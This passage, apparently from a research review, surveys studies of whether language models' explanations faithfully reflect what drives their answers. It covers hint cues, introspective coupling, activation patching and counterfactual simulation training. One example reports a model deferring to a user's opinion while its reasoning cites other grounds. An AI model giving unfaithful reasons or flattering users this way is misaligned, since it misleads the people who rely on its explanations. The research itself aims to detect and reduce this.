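Explanations that GPT-3 wrote after seeing the correct labels gave much of the benefit of human ones. They raised accuracy by 8.3 points on fact checking and 10.1 on entailment, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations. About a quarter of the gain did not require relevant explanations. Explanations swapped between examples with the same label were irrelevant to the text but still added 2.85 points on average, compared with 10.25 for the right ones.

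In small models, correlation with the cue can fall because the model can no longer do the task. When BART-base was trained to write explanations, its correlation on entailment fell from 0.791 to 0.411, but its accuracy also fell, from 55.0 to 44.1 per cent. Even with no cue planted, this training reduced its accuracy from 85.6 to 46.2 per cent.

The two studies found different effects of adding more data. Ludan and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to 4,000 examples on two tasks where explanations had not helped against length and tense cues. Explanations went from lowering performance by one point to raising it by 8.4 points, because the ordinary models learned the cues more firmly. The strength of the cues probably accounts for much of the difference between the studies. In a test with one cue, explanations helped only when the cue's correlation with the label was above about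 0.8, and a word like "sleeping" occurs in too few SNLI pairs to reach that level. The studies also used models of very different sizes and placed the explanations at different points in the output.

Neither study checked the explanations against the models' behaviour. A model could have resisted a cue and still given the wrong reason for its answer.

### Training a model to report what a cue did

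Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models on records of their own behaviour instead of human rationales. In the main experiment, they gave the open-weight model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a line such as "Hint: A", then trained it to say how its answer would change if the hint were removed. In a second task, the model judged a Reddit user's conduct under different framings of the story, and in a third, it decided whether to comply with a request from a user with a stated role.

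Training on these explanations also changes the model's answers, so the explanations may end up describing behaviour the model no longer has. To limit this, Guo and colleagues minimised

L = L_expl + λ KL(original answers ‖ current answers).

The second term penalises the model for answering differently from its original version. Here λ is the weight on that penalty, whereas in earlier sections it was the weight on the explanation loss. The regularised version used λ = 1 and the unregularised version used λ = 0.

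Even the regularised model's answers changed somewhat during training. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. The trained model would report that removing the hint changes the answer to B if it had only learned its training explanations, but would report no change if it described its current behaviour. Guo and colleagues scored each explanation against both the original and the current behaviour.

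On all three tasks, the regularised model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than the behaviour it was trained to describe. Where the two conflicted, the explanations matched its current behaviour in 79 per cent of cases for hints, 82 per cent for the Reddit stories and 63 per cent for refusals. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. The unregularised model's answers had changed more, and its explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than its own.

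The researchers checked whether the regularised model's behaviour had only become easier to describe. Its F1 was above 88 for both changes and non-changes, so it had not learned to report "no change" every time. They also trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B to explain the regularised model. The copy was right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 88 per cent for the regularised model explaining itself.

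### Copying activations between prompts

Qwen could correctly predict the effect of an edit without using the process that produces its answers. It might have learned a separate rule, such as "hints change answers to hard questions". Guo and colleagues looked for a process shared by the predictions and the answers using activation patching, which copies internal activations from one prompt's run into another's.

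1. Choose two questions with the same hint, where removing the hint changes the model's answer to only one of them. One question is the source and the other the target.
2. Run the model on both. Copy the source's activations at one layer and token position into the run on the target, and measure how far the answer shifts towards the source's answer.
3. Add the question about removing the hint to both prompts. Copy activations at the same layer and position, and measure how far the explanation shifts.
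4. Repeat this across layers and positions, and correlate the shifts in the answer with the shifts in the explanation.

The shift is

(ℓ_patched − ℓ_target) / (ℓ_source − ℓ_target),

where ℓ is the model's output score. It is 0 if copying has no effect and 1 if it fully reproduces the source's score. For example, if the target's score is −2, the source's is 3 and copying raises the target's to 0, the shift is 2/5 = 0.4.

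The correlation was 0.89 for the regularised model, 0.53 for the unregularised model and 0.20 for the model before training. In the regularised model, the activations that most affected the answer were therefore largely those that most affected the explanation.

Input edits cannot show whether a model predicts their effects using the states that determine its answers, because another model could predict them equally well using a separate rule. Copying activations can distinguish the two models if the separate rule relies on different internal states. A high correlation between a model's two outputs could mean only that both use the same information, such as the difficulty of the question, even though the model processes it separately for each.

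The comparison with the untrained model is also weak, because that model explained its behaviour correctly only 14 to 18 per cent of the time when given a few examples. The unregularised model is a better comparison.

Guo and colleagues ran a further test, with less clear results. They compared shifts in the explanation with shifts in the answer to the question without its hint, which is the answer the explanation has to predict. The shifts were correlated when the researchers copied from a question where the hint mattered to one where it did not, but not when they copied in the other direction. They do not explain the difference. This test was noisier than the main one because the copied positions contained different words.

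### When explanations follow changes in behaviour

The model's explanations followed its current behaviour even at λ = 0.005. Guo and colleagues suggest that the training explanations must stay close to what the model currently does. To test this, they rewrote the training explanations at every step so that a chosen share was correct for the current model. Coupling appeared when at least 70 per cent were correct, but at 60 per cent or less the model's explanations matched neither its current nor its original behaviour well.

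Other results fit this account less well. Higher learning rates moved the model further from the behaviour described in its training explanations, yet its explanations then matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour by a wider margin. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this as counter-evidence. They also trained Qwen on explanations of a Llama model's behaviour, which matched Qwen's own explanations for only 53 per cent of examples. Qwen's explanations still described its own current behaviour best, although their accuracy fell from 88 to 69 per cent. The 53 per cent agreement is below the 70 per cent threshold, but another model's explanations may affect training differently from randomly chosen wrong ones.

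The most convincing evidence that the model had not memorised its explanations comes from invented science questions. Guo and colleagues trained the model to answer these questions but trained it to explain its answers only on real ones. It then correctly explained the effect of hints on 90.5 per cent of the invented questions. A regularised model that had not learned the invented answers did no better than chance at explaining the first model's behaviour.

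Each model was trained and tested on only one kind of task with fixed wording, so it is unclear how far the result extends. The method also fits the explanation to what the model relies on, whereas rationale supervision tries to make the model rely on what people consider a good reason. A model that accurately reports the influence of a hint may still follow that hint.

### Reasoning that helps predict other answers

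In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) applied a similar idea to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They inserted cues, such as a professor's supposed opinion, into two-option questions. A second model read the reasoning and answer, then predicted what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to acknowledge the cue's influence, and training favoured versions that led to correct predictions.

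On entailment questions, the second model detected 87 per cent of cue-driven answers, up from 12 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Its predictions without the reasoning hardly improved, so the gain came from the reasoning text rather than from a change in the answers.

In one example, a user asks whether eating a husband's donut was wrong and adds that they think it was not. Before training, the model agreed, and its reasoning noted the user's opinion but justified the answer on other grounds. After training, it gave reasons for the opposite view, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer. Training changed only the displayed explanation, but made it more faithful, because the model had already been following the user's opinion.

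The method worked much less well for other edits. When the edited question asked about "least" instead of "most", or about a different substance, predictions improved by only about 2 points, and on two of four datasets the gain came from the answers themselves becoming easier to predict. The method also worked less well for cues against an option, such as a note marking it incorrect. A combined score for detecting influence and avoiding false alarms rose from 53 to 57 for these cues, compared with 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an option. The models may therefore have learned to acknowledge particular kinds of influence more than to describe their reasoning in general.

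### Written rationales about persuasive images

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared training on written rationales with training on answers alone. The models judged whether an image was persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home". Larger models wrote the training rationales after seeing the correct labels. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two labels, over five seeds.

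| Model | Before training | Answers only | Rationales and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.2 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65.2 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.7 | 72.1 | 75.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 50.6 | 72.9 | 72.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the answers. Only Gemma gained more than about a point from the rationales.

Lee and colleagues then measured three properties of the rationales:

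- **Groundedness:** whether the image supports what the rationale claims about it, as judged by GPT-6 Astra.
- **Consistency:** whether GPT-5 can infer the model's answer from the rationale alone.
- **Sensitivity:** whether the model becomes less confident in its answer when an image editor weakens the evidence that the rationale cites.

Sensitivity is the only one of the three that tests reliance. For an image I, an edited image I′, a message m and the model's answer ŷ, it uses

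Δ = log p(ŷ | I, m) − log p(ŷ | I′, m),

and counts a rationale as faithful if Δ is above zero.

Models trained only on answers were poor at writing rationales when asked, so Lee and colleagues used models rewarded for correct answers through reinforcement learning as the answer-only comparison. Average groundedness was 61.5 per cent before training, 67.6 after training with rewards for answers and 79.3 after training on written rationales. Rationale training also improved consistency by about 7 points over the reward-trained models. But sensitivity was highest before any training, so although the trained models wrote rationales that fitted the image and the answer better, their answers depended less reliably on the evidence they cited.

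This looks as if training changed only the explanation, but the evidence is not conclusive. Each model's image was edited according to that model's own rationale, so the edits differed between models, just as comprehensiveness deletes different tokens for each model. The score also counts a tiny fall in confidence as much as a large one, and people judged only 74.9 per cent of the edits successful. Applying the same edits to every model would show more clearly whether rationale training had changed what the answers depended on.

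### Choosing the edits

A model can also supply the edit itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models to change an input so that their own answer changes, then checks whether the answer does change. The study also measures how small the edit is and how much it overlaps with human rationales, so it assesses faithfulness separately from plausibility. If a model changes "hate" to "love" in "I hate this movie", the edit is plausible, but it is faithful only if the model's answer also changes.

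The result can depend on who writes the edits and how. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models predict answers to edited questions, but the size of the benefit varied with the method of editing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that language models are sensitive to wording, and that even asking for an explanation can change how well they answer. An answer that changes after an edit may therefore reflect the new wording rather than the removal of a reason. Experimenters can estimate this effect by rewording inputs without changing their meaning and counting how often the answers change.
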